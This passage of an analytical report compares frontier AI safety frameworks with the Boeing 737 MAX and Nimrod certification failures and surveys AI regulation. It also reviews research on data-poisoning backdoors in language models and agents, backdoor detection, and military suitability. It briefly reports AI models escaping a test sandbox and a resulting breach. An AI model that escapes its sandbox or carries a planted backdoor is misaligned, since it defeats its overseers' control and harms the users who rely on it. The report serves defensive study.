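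The MAX's larger engines made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a control surface at the tail. MCAS relied on one of the two sensors that measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. If that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS could push the nose down in normal flight.

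Boeing relied on the pilots to correct this. FAA guidance for test flights allows one second to recognise a fault and three to react, and manufacturers had come to assume the same four seconds in their designs. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees a second, so the stabilizer would move just over one degree before the pilot responded, which Boeing thought manageable. If the pilot took ten seconds, it would move more than twice as far. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the four-second figure.

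In the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Democratic staff reconstructed what happened from about 600,000 pages of records:

| Date | At Boeing | What the FAA knew |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot takes more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and calls the result "catastrophic" | No evidence that Boeing told the FAA, although at least four authorized representatives knew |
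| June 2013 | Staff plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because a "new function" could mean more certification work and pilot training; an authorized representative agrees | No evidence that the representative told the FAA |
| March 2016 | Managers approve a redesign that lets MCAS move the stabilizer further at low speed; within hours, Boeing asks to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual | The officials who agree to the removal do not know about the redesign |
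| June 2016 | After a test flight, an authorized representative raises concerns about MCAS and faulty sensor readings; colleagues discount them | The representative does not tell the FAA |

Boeing did not repeat its failure analysis after the redesign. The chief project engineer who approved the redesign told the committee's staff he had not known that MCAS depended on a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had needed ten seconds. Boeing said no rule required it to share the simulator result. The committee's staff accepted this and conceded that not all of the representatives' omissions broke FAA rules.

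The FAA's own oversight also had gaps. Insurance Journal (2020), reporting on a certification timeline compiled by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG, 2020), said the FAA had at first reserved the right to review MCAS, then handed final approval back to Boeing late in the process. Boeing had not submitted certification documents detailing changes to MCAS, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). Courthouse News reported that FAA staff involved in flight tests knew about the changes, but the agency's certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training did not. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that FAA specialists with the full picture would probably have demanded a separate analysis, which would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the pilots' own pitch control.

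The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA issued an emergency directive on how pilots should respond, but let the fleet keep flying. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after another false reading, killing all 157 on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

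In 2021 the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and the delegation structure did not ensure that Boeing's representatives were independent enough.

Congress reformed delegated certification in December 2020 but kept it. AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”* reports that the act requires the FAA to approve each delegated employee directly and appoint safety advisers to keep in touch with them, and requires manufacturers to analyse the safety of design changes comprehensively. Business Traveler USA's *Congress Passes FAA Management Reform* adds that supervisors who pressure delegated staff can face civil penalties. The Congressional Research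 Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* lists mandatory safety management systems and a review of the guidance on how pilots interact with cockpit systems. Travel Weekly's *Pilots praise beefed-up FAA aircraft certification* reports that the FAA may no longer delegate approval of key safety features. That rule would have covered MCAS only if someone had recognised it as a key safety feature, and neither Boeing nor the FAA did.

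### The Nimrod safety case

Critics of frontier safety frameworks want developers to write proper safety cases and have outsiders judge them. The Royal Air Force nominally had both for its Nimrod patrol aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The most likely cause was fuel that overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and reached a hot duct. Engineers had created this danger through design changes between 1969 and 1989.

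In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have found the danger and prevented the loss. BAE Systems wrote the first two phases of the case between 2001 and 2005, a Ministry of Defence team completed it, and QinetiQ was the independent adviser. BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the duct fire hazard, and Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately kept the scale of this from the ministry. The ministry's team later rated the duct fire hazard "tolerable". QinetiQ approved BAE's work without reading any of its reports.

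Haddon-Cave attributed much of this to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People who assumed the aircraft was safe treated the safety case as paperwork. QinetiQ had the organisational separation that the functional safety standards require at the highest grade, but it did not do the work of an assessor, and the ministry had failed to appoint a proper independent auditor. The Nimrod case therefore shows that a requirement for an outside signature can be met without an assessment, but it is poor evidence against outside assessment itself.

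According to the *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the ministry accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations, including an independent airworthiness authority and a new approach to safety cases. One recommendation was to bring safety cases in-house and rename them "risk cases". These risk cases would have replaced safety cases, unlike the adversarial risk cases that Clymer and colleagues propose.

### The same mechanisms at AI developers

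Boeing's representatives worked under strong commercial pressure. A contract with Southwest Airlines would have cost Boeing at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA had required simulator training for the MAX. With 200 firm orders and 191 options, the total would have been between $200 million and nearly $400 million. In a 2016 internal survey that a whistleblower gave to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

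No comparable public survey exists of the people who evaluate AI models, but their employers' written rules offer them little protection. When Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks, seven scored zero for internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail a role like an executive risk officer. They also found that some companies had weakened commitments between versions without a clear justification, and that several measured their own risk against their competitors'.

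Anthropic made the most prominent change of this kind in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy dropped a unilateral promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable, a promise that could have required it to pause. Anthropic argues that a pause by careful developers would let the least careful set the pace. The new version also added Risk Reports. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

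These answers are partly right, because a company that pauses alone may achieve little. But Boeing could have made the same argument about Airbus. Aviation solves this problem by requiring both manufacturers to hold a certificate, so neither gains by lowering its own standard. Anthropic's reasoning is an argument for rules that bind all developers.

A more technical problem is that a system can change after it has been assessed. Boeing first designed MCAS as a fairly mild function for one kind of high-speed manoeuvre, then made it more powerful and used it in another kind of manoeuvre. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the hazard assessments had not kept up with these changes. New tools, new instructions or weaker safeguards can change what an AI model can do just as much, even if nobody retrains it.

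The Hugging Face break-in is the closest parallel. OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards for the test, and let it continue after seeing models escape the sandbox in May 2026. As with the representative's concerns in June 2016, people inside the company had relevant evidence and carried on. OpenAI has since acknowledged that acting on the earlier signals could have prevented the breach, and it has tightened its controls. Its response was faster and more candid than Boeing's, but it was voluntary, and nobody outside the company had been entitled to know what happened in May.

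The FAA's oversight office was short of specialists, and some of its engineers had little experience with key technical aspects of the MAX. Delegation makes both problems worse over time if the skilled work and the people who can do it move to the manufacturer. In a draft 2020 survey of FAA safety staff, 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated too much.

Governments never acquired expertise in frontier AI in the first place. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal framework in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would evaluate models. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that such evaluations need access to the models, testing methods and technical talent, none of which the government currently has. Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would develop the methods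 with the companies it evaluates. OpenAI argues for this on the grounds that governments have resources no developer can match, such as classified intelligence and weapons expertise, and that democratic institutions should set the rules. Cooperation may well be the quickest way to build a competent evaluator, but an evaluator that learns its methods from the companies may also adopt their assumptions.

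The parallel with the Nimrod's paperwork is weaker. Feakins and colleagues warn that frontier safety cases could become "paper safety", documents that merely confirm a decision, but they also say the researchers use rigorous methods and don't intend this. OpenAI gave GPT-5 a precautionary rating and Anthropic admitted doubts about Claude Opus 4.7, so in these cases neither developer simply assumed its model was "safe anyway". But Haddon-Cave could count the Nimrod's open hazards because he had the hazard log. Frontier developers publish conclusions and selected evidence, so an outsider cannot tell what share of the known hazards is still open.

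### Where the comparison fails

Boeing's staff made their findings under federal law, for the FAA, which could refuse a certificate or ground the fleet. Staff who evaluate AI models usually do so for their employer, under a policy it can rewrite. Boeing could not rewrite the rules, but it could negotiate exceptions. It won one for the MAX, for example, by persuading the FAA that a modern crew-alerting system would be impractical and too expensive.

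Delegation also has a long and mostly good record. In the five years before the Joint Authorities Technical Review, airliners worldwide averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and only one airline passenger had died in the United States in more than ten years. Most aviation authorities delegate, and the review's specialists held that the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays engaged. Investigators studied the MAX because it crashed, so the case cannot show that companies that assess themselves usually fail.

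The difference in rules strengthens the critics' argument, since voluntary frameworks lack most of the protections that aviation had, and even those proved insufficient. Developers can reply that aviation's good record shows self-assessment can work when the people doing it are competent and honest. But aviation earned that record partly by learning from accidents. Stelling and colleagues note that some harms from AI could be irreversible or global, which would leave little chance to learn in this way. Regulators grounded the MAX after two crashes, but a developer that misjudged how much a model could help someone make a pathogen might discover the mistake only after the harm was beyond repair.

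### What now binds developers

Frontier safety frameworks are no longer purely voluntary, but most of the new law requires companies to keep their commitments without specifying what those commitments must be.

| Measure | Main duty | Who decides how much risk is acceptable | Outside evaluation | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a framework and follow it; report serious incidents | The developer | Not required | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
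| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Largely the same, with faster incident reports | The developer | Not required | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Assess and reduce systemic risks; supply the EU's AI Office with a framework that meets set criteria | The developer, using criteria it must write down and justify | Required, with exceptions | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or recall |
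| US executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary clearance before release | No binding limit | Voluntary | None for declining |

SB 53 covers the models that large frontier developers release or use internally. It would have made Anthropic's February change public but would not have prevented it. Stelling and colleagues observe that the law is unclear about what counts as a developer breaking its own framework, and vague frameworks make this harder to settle. The maximum fine for a violation is about what Boeing stood to lose on a single Southwest aircraft.

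In February 2026, within weeks of the law taking effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards its framework required for a model with High cybersecurity capability. OpenAI replied that it had complied, because the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, and GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. The dispute shows that a company writing its own rules can also argue with some authority about what they were meant to require.

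New York's act likewise requires developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and OpenAI cites both acts and Illinois's SB 315 as evidence of a consensus. Khan is more doubtful that there is one, because the state laws, the European code and the voluntary commitments use different definitions, thresholds and reporting formats.

The European rules go further. The AI Act binds providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Signing the Code of Practice is optional, but a company that does not sign must show compliance another way. Signatories must set acceptance criteria for each systemic risk, build in a safety margin, and go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. They must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched and found nobody suitable.

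AI Now would object to much in those acceptance criteria. The code lets a company define its risk tiers by what a model can do, so a capability threshold can serve as an acceptance criterion without any figure for expected harm. The company is also the first to judge whether its model passes. The main advance is that the European Commission can challenge that judgement and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These enforcement powers, which were due to begin in August 2026, are the closest equivalent in these measures to the FAA's power to ground an aircraft.

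No comparable federal law existed in the United States as of June 2026. When the Commerce Department suspended Fable 5 that month, it relied on export controls. Two representatives had published a draft bill, and the leading developers had made proposals. Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them, and a developer could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. An independent auditor would check each year whether the developer had followed the safety requirements, including its own framework. Khan notes that the audit would not test whether the developer's public reports were complete.

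Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on the FAA, in which the government could block or reverse a release. That would address the weakness in Anthropic's own February change, because competitors would face the same limit. The regulator would also need enough specialists to use this power well, and the FAA did not have enough for the Boeing 737 MAX.

OpenAI's proposal would also override the state laws. Khan warns that Congress can cancel state laws at once, whereas CAISI would need years to develop ways of measuring loss of control or AI self-improvement. In the meantime, developers could be free of SB 53 and subject to a federal evaluation that nobody yet knows how to carry out.

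## Whether web-scale training data rules out military use

Aviation regulators mostly guard against honest mistakes and commercial pressure, but a defence ministry must also ask whether an enemy has tampered with what it is buying. This question is hard to answer for a general-purpose model because developers train such models on huge numbers of web pages that strangers wrote and can change.

In *Mind the Gap* (October 2024), Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker concluded that it "may be necessary to insulate military AI systems and personal data" from commercial models. (Whittaker works at Signal, which runs an encrypted messaging service.) They give two arguments, which call for different remedies. One is about personal data in models that anyone can use, including an enemy. The other is about the security of armed forces that adopt those models.

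### Personal data in commercial models

Intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR) is the military work of finding out what is happening in a conflict and whom or what to strike. Much of it depends on information about people, such as their names, jobs and movements. Commercial models learn some of this information because developers train them on scraped web pages and sometimes on data from brokers. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that this training links data collected for advertising to military target lists, and that enemies can exploit the link too.

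They see no reliable way to break the link afterwards. Outsiders have recovered pieces of training data by querying a model, so keeping its weights secret does not protect the data. Developers can try to make a model "unlearn" a record, but research they cite found that the update itself can let an attacker reconstruct the record. They also criticise policymakers for concentrating on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A US executive order of 2023, for example, required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that almost no model had reached and that was unrelated to personal data.

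The examples given by Khlaaf and colleagues suggest that keeping personal data out of training would not be enough to rule out military use. The gravest are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, Israeli systems that used personal data to help choose targets in Gaza, where many civilians died. Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that none of these is a general-purpose model and treat them as a precedent. In another example, someone connected smart glasses to a face-search service and passed the web pages it found to a language model, which worked out a stranger's name and job. In a third, Primer Technologies, a defence contractor, advertised a system that writes targeting reports from open sources. In the last two cases the personal information reached the model while someone was using it, so a model trained on no personal data could have done much the same work.

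Removing personal data from training would still protect people's privacy and leave less for attackers to extract. But an enemy could buy the same data from a broker and give it to any capable model. *Mind the Gap* does not measure how much more an enemy learns from a model's training data than from brokers and search engines.

This argument also has little bearing on what an army should buy. If the Pentagon gave up commercial models, its enemies could still query them. Privacy law is the better remedy, and Khlaaf and colleagues do call for limits on the personal data that goes into models. They also want restrictions on selling bulk personal data abroad to cover models trained on such data.

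### Ways into military systems

The second argument does concern what armies buy. If a military model is built on a publicly available commercial one, an enemy can study the commercial model. Khlaaf and colleagues cite research in which attacks developed on one model also worked on others, and conclude that an enemy could bypass guardrails added to the military version. Defences have improved since then, but not enough to refute the argument. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Second Key Update*, a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, found that attackers using inputs crafted to bypass a model's safeguards still succeeded about half the time when they had ten tries.

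An enemy could also tamper with the model during development by planting text on web pages that the developer will collect (data poisoning) or by recruiting some of the contract workers who rate the model's answers during training. Either method could create a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. If the model is connected to other defence systems, the enemy may be able to reach those as well.

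Khlaaf and colleagues blame much of this on missing records, because buyers of a commercial model cannot find out where all its data came from or who handled it. They quote the US Navy's chief information officer, Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, who said commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and were "not recommended for operational use cases".

### What a supply-chain record would contain

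Data provenance is the record of where training data came from, who could alter it and what was done to it. It matters more in security than in ordinary safety work, because an attacker can deliberately hide a fault where tests would miss it. Inspecting the model helps little, since poisoned text leaves only small changes spread across the weights, and nobody can reliably trace those changes to the sentences that caused them. The buyer therefore has to rely more on knowing who could have tampered with the data.

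Records also help after an attack is discovered. A ministry that learns of a poisoned website needs to know which of its models trained on that site and when the developer copied it, much as an airline uses a batch number to find the aircraft with defective bolts.

For a model that summarises intelligence reports, the record might look like this:

| Part of the supply chain | What the record states | Question it helps to answer |
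|---|---|---|
| Collected text | Source, date, who could edit it, and a cryptographic hash of each file | Did the model train on a site now known to be compromised? |
| Filtering and rewriting | Tools, versions, and what they removed or changed | Would the planted text have got through? |
| Human labour | Who wrote or rated each batch of examples | Which batches did a suspect worker handle? |
| Base model | Developer, version and hash of the weights | Does this model descend from an affected one? |
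| Later training | Data, code and staff involved | Could someone have added the behaviour afterwards? |
| Delivery | Digital signatures and a log of access to the weights | Is the installed copy the one that the testers examined? |

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. It can show that a document has not changed since it was collected, but not that the document was harmless to begin with. Provenance records are therefore strong evidence that a document is harmless if it comes from an archive with a few known editors, but weak evidence if it comes from a public forum that anyone could edit.

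### The poisoning experiments

Early research on poisoning mostly assumed that attackers could get their text or images into a training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed that they could. Several large image datasets were lists of web links, and the content behind a link could change after the curators checked it. For $60, the team could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two popular datasets, which had been enough to poison a model in some earlier experiments. They knew of no real attack on a dataset of this kind. They warned the maintainers of ten datasets, and six adopted hashes to detect changed files.

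In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published what was then the largest experiment on poisoning a language model's initial training. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. About 250 documents were enough to poison models of every size, while 100 were too few. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would have made the largest models the hardest to poison.

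The planted backdoor only made the model write gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared. The team measured this before the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, so the experiment did not show whether the backdoor would survive in a finished product. In a smaller test of a different behaviour, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. Anthropic wrote in its account of the study that it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

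Two studies from 2026 fill part of that gap, though their findings on size differ. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (July 2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues estimated how often text from public comment sections reaches training data. About 3.4% of the web pages they sampled had comments. In simulations, 72% of planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those then survived the usual filters. Together, these figures give an overall rate of about 0.13%. By comparison, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in one large open training set.

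The team also trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, then gave them clean instruction training. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the bias, but a model with 709 million kept less than 15%.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend in October, with a more dangerous behaviour. They trained agents to issue an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. When they poisoned 0.1% of the initial training text, the behaviour survived all the clean training that followed. Each agent got 32 attempts at every test prompt. With the more effective of two triggers, the agent with 4 billion parameters issued the command at least once on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 13.1% for the agent with 600 million. An average rate as low as about 8% per attempt could produce the higher figure, but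 an agent in regular use gets many attempts. The less effective trigger worked on 10.5% of prompts at the larger size. When the team cut the poison to 2,500 documents, that trigger still worked on 1.4%, though they tested this in only one training run.

The two studies used different behaviours and training methods, so nobody can confidently extend either trend to a frontier model, which may be hundreds of times larger. They still support a modest version of the second argument, that outsiders can get text into training data and that later clean training can't be relied on to remove its effects. It is unknown whether anyone has done this to a model that an army uses.

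### Filtering and testing

Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker must commit to the planted text before the defender inspects the data and the model. This helps only if the inspection detects the poisoning. If 250 documents are enough to poison a model, as in the 2025 study, a filter must remove more than 75% of the planted documents when an attacker gets 1,000 into the raw data, and more than 97.5% when the attacker gets 10,000 in.

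Current filters select for language and quality and aren't designed to detect planted text. So in Graf and colleagues' simulations, planted comments survived filtering at a rate similar to ordinary ones. Having another model rewrite the text removed the less natural kinds of planted text but preserved about two-thirds of the claims meant to change a model's beliefs.

Filtering answers the argument about personal data better than the one about poisoning. Removing 95% of home addresses solves most of that problem, but if a filter misses even 5% of poisoned documents, those may be enough for the attack to work. Bengio and colleagues warn that developers can hardly be sure of removing all harmful material from datasets this large, and the same is presumably true of personal data. Filtering also can't stop someone from giving a model personal data later.

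Capability evaluations are little use for detecting backdoors. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored within one point of clean ones on average on general benchmarks. Tools built to find backdoors do better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner caught 36 of 41 models with backdoors that always produced the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. If 1% of the models on the market were poisoned, a model that passed the scan would have about a 0.12% chance of being poisoned.

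That calculation assumes that a real backdoor would resemble those in the test. In a harder test, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models, which wrote insecure code in varied ways. The largest model in the evaluation had 14 billion parameters. Another method, in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), found phrases close to a hidden trigger without setting off the behaviour. Investigators could use such phrases as a lead, but they would still have to work out what the model was hiding.

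IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, spent several years on this problem. In the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues conclude that no single organisation can practically vet all the outside data and models it uses. Methods that detect backdoors by looking for statistical oddities in the weights work much better on small models than on large ones. Searching for the trigger itself works better but takes far more computing. Even after finding a backdoor, nobody knows how to remove it with certainty while keeping the model's normal performance.

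The programme also found "natural" trojans, which no attacker planted. An image model might learn to associate cows with grass, and an enemy who discovered this shortcut could exploit it. A perfect provenance record would not prevent this. Reese and colleagues therefore recommend combining provenance checks with careful sourcing, filters on the running model and continuous monitoring.

### Government versions and controlled data

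Suppliers can also offer a separate version of a model on a classified network. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that US officials had described early deployments of frontier models tuned for military use. At the time, the Pentagon was moving its classified work away from Anthropic, which it had labelled a "supply chain risk" in a separate dispute.

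A closed network blocks some attacks, because outsiders can't query the military copy and a command that tries to contact an attacker's server can't reach it. But isolation doesn't change what the model has already learned. A tuned version of a commercial model may keep any backdoor and personal data the original had. A trigger can still arrive in documents analysts bring in from outside, and Hu and colleagues' more effective trigger was ordinary text that a user's own request might contain. Some harmful behaviours also work without an outside connection. For example, a model could mislead commanders by leaving one type of vehicle out of its summaries.

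The isolation may also weaken over time. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from a Washington think tank, predicts that pressure to give models wider access will grow as they become more capable. It also argues that officials making high-stakes decisions need to understand how a model was trained as well as test its outputs. This is a reason to ask for provenance records even when the network is secure.

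Training a military model from scratch on controlled data would address more of the tampering problem, but the model would probably be less capable. Bengio and colleagues describe the link between a model's performance and the size and diversity of its dataset as well established, but are less certain which features of the data matter. The 2025 poisoning study used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for efficient training. By that rule, 10 billion tokens of controlled text, or roughly 75,000 books of 100,000 words each, would suit a model with 500 million parameters, which is smaller than any model in the study. A ministry could add licensed books and newspapers, but every new source increases the number of people who could have altered the data.

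How much a model loses without web-scale training data depends on its task. A model that sorts maintenance reports may need little general knowledge, and Khlaaf and colleagues note that narrow models can be more effective at a given task. An assistant that drafts plans in several languages would lose more. Khlaaf and colleagues also have doubts about military-only models, which would still make errors and could leak data to an enemy who observed their outputs. They ask governments to find out whether such models are feasible and more accurate.

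| Reply | Personal data used for surveillance and targeting | Tampering and attacks learned on public models |
|---|---|---|
| Filter the training data | Reduces what the model memorises; no effect on data supplied later | Works only if it catches nearly all the planted text |
| Test and scan the model | Can measure how much personal data it leaks | Finds some backdoors; less proven on large models |
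| Run a government version on a closed network | No effect on what enemies do with the public version | Blocks outside queries and connections; leaves learned behaviour in place |
| Keep provenance records | Show which personal data went in | Narrow down who could have tampered; help to trace affected models |
| Train only on controlled data | Protects the military model's data only | Keeps most outsiders away from the training data; costs ability |

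None of these replies can show that a large model is free of backdoors. That is a good reason not to rely on such a model alone where one triggered failure could kill people, but a weaker reason to ban it from summarising reports for an analyst who checks the originals. Because no one can guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they run. This is close to the outside guards that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, and it works whether a dangerous action comes from an enemy or from an ordinary error. It also has the same limit, since a guard can block a forbidden command more easily than it can detect a missing vehicle.

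### American and British rules

Congress has accepted part of the second argument. Section 1513 of the US defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys. The framework must address risks such as tampering, theft and supply chain risks, "including counterfeit parts or data poisoning risks", as quoted by the law firm Freshfields. Section 1512 requires a cybersecurity policy for AI across the department, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation.

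Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* explains that once the Pentagon has developed the framework, it must add the framework to its contract rules and its cybersecurity certification scheme for contractors. Suppliers might then have to account for their training data. But AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) notes that the Pentagon must weigh costs against benefits when it tailors the requirements, so it could decide that full records for web-scale data are too expensive. The law requires the Pentagon to manage the risk of poisoned data, which is a much weaker requirement than separating military models from commercial ones.

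A Senate bill would go somewhat further on oversight. In October, Vincent (2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*) reported that the bill would create new reporting requirements for large AI contractors, but that the accompanying guidance would be voluntary.

The UK Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, its directive on adopting AI safely and responsibly, in November 2024. The ministry requires that its independent safety auditors have reasonable access to a contractor's records, but this may not help much with training data, because a British contractor that built a system on an American model might not have the training records. In its 2025 Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, the British government asks developers to document where they obtained public training data and how they used it. The code is voluntary and not specific to defence, so the ministry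 would need to put that request into its contracts to enforce it.

### Experiments that could settle the dispute

To test the argument about personal data, researchers could recruit volunteers and measure how much analysts can discover about them. One group of analysts would use only search engines and broker data, a second would add a commercial model, and a third would instead add an equally capable model trained without personal data. If the second and third groups did equally well, personal data in the training set would matter little for targeting, and governments should concentrate on brokers and on how people use models. If the second group did clearly better than the third, the result would support the argument in *Mind the Gap*, which currently lacks such evidence.

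The main uncertainty about tampering is what happens in much larger models. A developer could plant a harmless but complicated behaviour in a large model that it never releases, then put the model through normal later training. A separate team would try to find the behaviour, first by testing alone and then with the provenance records. IARPA's programme set a precedent by testing detection tools on models it kept hidden from the competing teams. The same developer could also train two models of equal size, one on the open web and one on controlled data, and compare them on the tasks analysts actually do. This would show ministries how much ability they would give up by training models only on controlled data.

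## Whether general-purpose models are fit for safety-critical and military functions

A model trained only on vetted data could still mistranslate a message or confuse two buildings. Vetting guards against tampering, but an army also needs to know how often the model makes ordinary mistakes in the job it will do. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that nobody can yet show this to the standard that the most dangerous military work requires. Their argument can be set out in four steps:

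1. Some military functions are safety-critical.
2. A safety-critical function needs evidence that the system meets criteria set for that use.
3. General-purpose models cannot now supply that evidence.
4. So general-purpose models are unfit for those functions.

The conclusion is about the evidence for a model's reliability, so a model might be reliable enough and still be unfit in this sense if nobody has shown that it is reliable.

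### Which military functions are safety-critical

Selecting bombing targets is safety-critical, but most office work is not. The Defense Standardization Program's *Demystifying GenAI.mil for Standards Research* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of staff asking the Pentagon's AI platform which microcircuits failed a thermal shock test and which parts could replace them. A wrong answer could lead to a weak part being used in a weapon, but only if the usual component tests also failed to detect the weakness.

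AI that only advises can still be safety-critical, because that depends on what happens when its output is wrong. Defenders of military AI often point out that it only advises, and Khlaaf and Myers West themselves call it a support or automation function, not a weapon. They cite reports that Israeli forces used general-purpose models to transcribe and translate intercepted messages in Gaza, where a mistranslated sentence can put someone on a target list. Such models have been less accurate in Arabic than in English.

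The first premise is therefore true, but it has to be applied to one function at a time and doesn't support a ban on every military use.

### What MIL-STD-882 and military tests require

*MIL-STD-882E*, a conference presentation by Gill (2012), lists the eight elements of the US military's system safety standard. Engineers document their approach, identify hazards, assess the risks, identify ways to reduce them, apply those measures, verify and validate the reduction, get the remaining risk formally accepted, and manage it for the rest of the system's life. A hazard that could kill someone is in the worst severity category. In the risk matrix shown in slides from NDIA, a defence industry association, the risk from such a hazard is high if it arises occasionally or more often, serious if it is remote, and medium if it is improbable.

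Software is assessed differently, as it is under the SILs. According to another NDIA presentation, the team assesses how much control the software has over the hazard and combines that with the severity to determine a "level of rigor", meaning how much analysis and testing the software needs. The control categories run from software that acts by itself, through software that only informs an operator, to software with no effect on safety. If the team doesn't do the required work, the hazard receives a risk level that reflects the omission.

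Developers can't excuse themselves by saying that nobody can calculate a language model's failure rate, because the standard never required one for software. It requires analysis of the design and, at the highest level of rigour, of the code as well, and nobody knows how to do this analysis for a trained model. The standard gives some support to the argument that humans make the decisions, since it requires less rigour for advisory software. But the lower requirement makes sense only if the operator has the time and information to disagree with the software.

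AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* states that programmes must assess hazards from AI and autonomy as part of this process. However, the standard binds a supplier only when a contract calls for it. If the contract specifies no tasks, only the definitions and general requirements are mandatory, according to Document Center's *MIL-STD-882 System Safety*. A hazard analysis for systems of systems, which would trace how an error in one program affects the next, is therefore required only if the contract specifies it.

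Military testing also goes well beyond scoring a model on a benchmark. Khlaaf and Myers West describe a sequence of war games, simulations, technical assessments and exercises with live forces, followed by more tests once the system is in service. They object that Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to determine how to evaluate general-purpose models, took a capability evaluation approach instead. A unit designed for "rapid user-centric experimentation" then replaced the task force.

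American policy has since become slightly more specific. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists an instruction on operational and live-fire testing from December 2024 and a guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems during development from February 2025. But Fasano and Silva (2026) reported in June that programme managers still lacked standardised processes for validating AI in older command-and-control systems. A U.S. Senate (2026) bill from the same month would make it policy to use AI as widely as practicable with "continuous and rigorous human oversight". Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, argue that the measures before Congress leave important gaps in civilian protection.

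Air Force Times reported that a March 2026 memo made the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting software, an official programme and pushed for its use in every branch of the military by September.

Britain has an AI directive, JSP 936, and a broader defence safety standard that uses safety cases. A general-purpose model could not have a safety case by itself because it has no single application, but a particular tool built on the model might.

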